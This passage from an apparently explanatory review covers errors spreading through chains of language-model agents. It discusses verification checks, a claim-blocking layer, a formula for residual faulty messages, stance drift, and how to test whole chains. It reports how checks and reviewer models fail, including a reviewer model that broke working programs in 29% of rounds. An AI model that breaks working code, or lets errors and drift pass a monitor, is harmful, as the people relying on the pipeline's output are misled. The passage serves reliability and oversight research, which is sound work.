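Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of a check matters more than the method. But no agent remained to correct the errors that their final check reported, so the comparison also reflects whether anyone acted on the results. In a separate run with a different model, a similar program could still find 67% of the false figures in the final text. A final check might therefore have done much better if the report had been sent back for correction.

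The first check caught 75% of the false figures, and all three together caught 77%. Early checks had an advantage here because the experimenters planted every error just before the first check. Later checks should matter more in a chain where each agent adds its own errors.

The checks added only about 0.9 seconds in total, in a chain where each agent took three to five seconds. Their main drawback was that the reports' scores for internal consistency fell from 4.44 out of 5 with the final check to 3.93, mostly because agents often deleted a false figure without inserting the right one. The scores did not measure accuracy, so they did not reflect the reduction in false figures.

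Finding an error achieves little if the next agent can still use it. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested a layer of software that splits the messages between agents into single claims, checks them and blocks the unsafe ones. It kept planted errors out of the final result in roughly nine out of ten runs. With blocking switched off, it was hardly better than no protection, although the system used more tokens than any other version in that comparison. The strictest setting used 2.7 times as many tokens per successful run as the fastest one, but protected only five percentage points more of the runs.

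#### New errors after the check

Anand and Singh (2026), in *Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation*, derive a limit on what checks can achieve. In their idealised chain, each agent makes a new error with probability *g*, and a check catches an inherited error with probability *ρ*. The share of faulty messages settles at

*m* = *g* / (*g* + *ρ* − *gρ*).

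If *g* is 10% and there are no checks, every message is eventually faulty. Checks that catch 24% of inherited errors reduce the eventual share of faulty messages to 32%. Even perfect checks leave it at 10%, because an agent can make a new error after the check.

The re-anchoring model with the corresponding numbers ended lower, at 0.24, because its agents returned to the evidence after rewriting, which also undid part of their own shift. This suggests comparing both the message each agent receives and the one it sends with the source. Anand and Singh's results come from mathematics and simulation, and both authors assume that new errors and missed errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same model writes and checks.

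#### Reviewers with nothing to compare

A reviewer without outside evidence can do more harm than good. In *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It* (Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon, 2026), two small models repeatedly looked for bugs in short programs and tried to fix them. The models saw the current code but no test results or earlier versions.

Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did worst when it made one small edit per round at a temperature of 0. In chains that started from correct programs, a round broke a working program 29% of the time. In chains that started from faulty ones, a round repaired a faulty program only 2% of the time. When the model rewrote the whole file, these figures were 17% and 10%. Some chains kept alternating between a working version and a broken one. A model that reviews programs this way is another step in the chain, with its own tendencies. Stronger models may do less damage, but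 they would have no more evidence to work from.

Models also have difficulty checking whether a text conveys the intended opinion. In *Stance Drift*, Liu, Bien and colleagues (2026) gave a model one of five stances on a debate topic, from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", and had it write an argument. A fresh copy then had to identify the stance from the argument. Over 112 topics, GPT-5.4 recovered the original stance 59% of the time. The only tested remedy that helped substantially was asking both copies to check and revise their answers and giving them more room to reason, which raised the figure to 78%. Only the first copy could compare its draft with the assigned stance, which was in its prompt.

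People could be reviewers with different dispositions from the model's, but there seems to be no published trial of human review inside a chain of models. The nearest evidence is a small, single-topic comparison in *Stance Drift* in which people identified the stances. It suggests that drift arises both when a model writes the argument and when a model reads it.

Singh and Pawar's program would have missed the influence of the Threads comments. Only 4.9% of the agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments, but agents whose reasons repeated none of these claims still moved by 0.147 towards recall, and the reasons became more negative in tone. The program would also have missed the falling urgency in the valve report. To catch such changes, a reviewer would have to compare the tone and urgency of each message with the source.

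### Testing a whole chain

Developers can only find out whether these measures work by testing the chain they intend to run, with its actual prompts, tools and checks. A prompt that asks for accuracy can hide a tendency to drift, as it did in the rumour chain that *The PIMMUR Principles* re-examined.

As in any test for an attractor, the starting texts should lie on both sides of the suspected level, and the results should be compared with a baseline of random deletion. For the chemical company, the texts could be urgent and calm reports of the same fault.

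Running the same reports with and without access to the inspector's original would show how much rereading helps. Hsu and colleagues plant a known influence in some chains and compare them with matched chains that lack it, which measures how quickly inherited influence fades. This comparison cannot reveal a disposition that all the chains share, because subtracting one set of results from the other removes it. Detecting a shared disposition requires an outside standard, such as established facts or the judgement of human readers.

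Liu and colleagues' method can be used to compare one step with many. They record the results in a transition matrix, a table of the probabilities of moving from each starting stance to each recovered stance. If the next stance depends only on the current one, multiplying the matrix by itself predicts the outcome of further rounds.

GPT-5.4 preserved "agree" only 15% of the time and "disagree" 14%, but it preserved each extreme stance at least 98% of the time. The most common change was from a moderate stance to the extreme one on the same side. Repeated rounds would probably push many moderate positions to an extreme and keep them there for a long time. The task may exaggerate this, since an argument for one side tends to sound firmer than the opinion behind it. Liu and colleagues did not run longer chains, so this prediction is untested. If longer chains did not follow it, their texts would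 have to contain something that the five stance labels miss.

A one-step test should also include texts from late in a chain, because a model may treat an ordinary report differently from the stripped-down version left after ten steps.

Evidence is mixed on whether a chain's early steps predict its end. *Geometric Dynamics of Agentic Loops in Large Language Models* argues that chains of paraphrase are predictable because their texts become steadily more similar. In the document edits that Laban and colleagues studied, the 19 models ranked almost the same after two edits as after 20, with a rank correlation of 0.97 calculated from the published scores. Short tests could therefore separate good models from bad ones, though not always models with similar scores.

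They were much worse at predicting the amount of damage. If every later pair of edits had done the same proportional damage as the first, Kimi K2.5 would have ended with a score of 39 and GPT-5 with 41. The models actually ended with 64 and 48.

Short tests can also miss rare but severe failures. The 38% failure rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro's 20-edit chains corresponds to about a 5% chance for each pair of edits, if failures were equally likely at any point. A test of one pair on each of ten documents would have had a 62% chance of missing them. Testing more documents would make the failures easier to find, but only a longer chain would show what later agents do with the damaged text.
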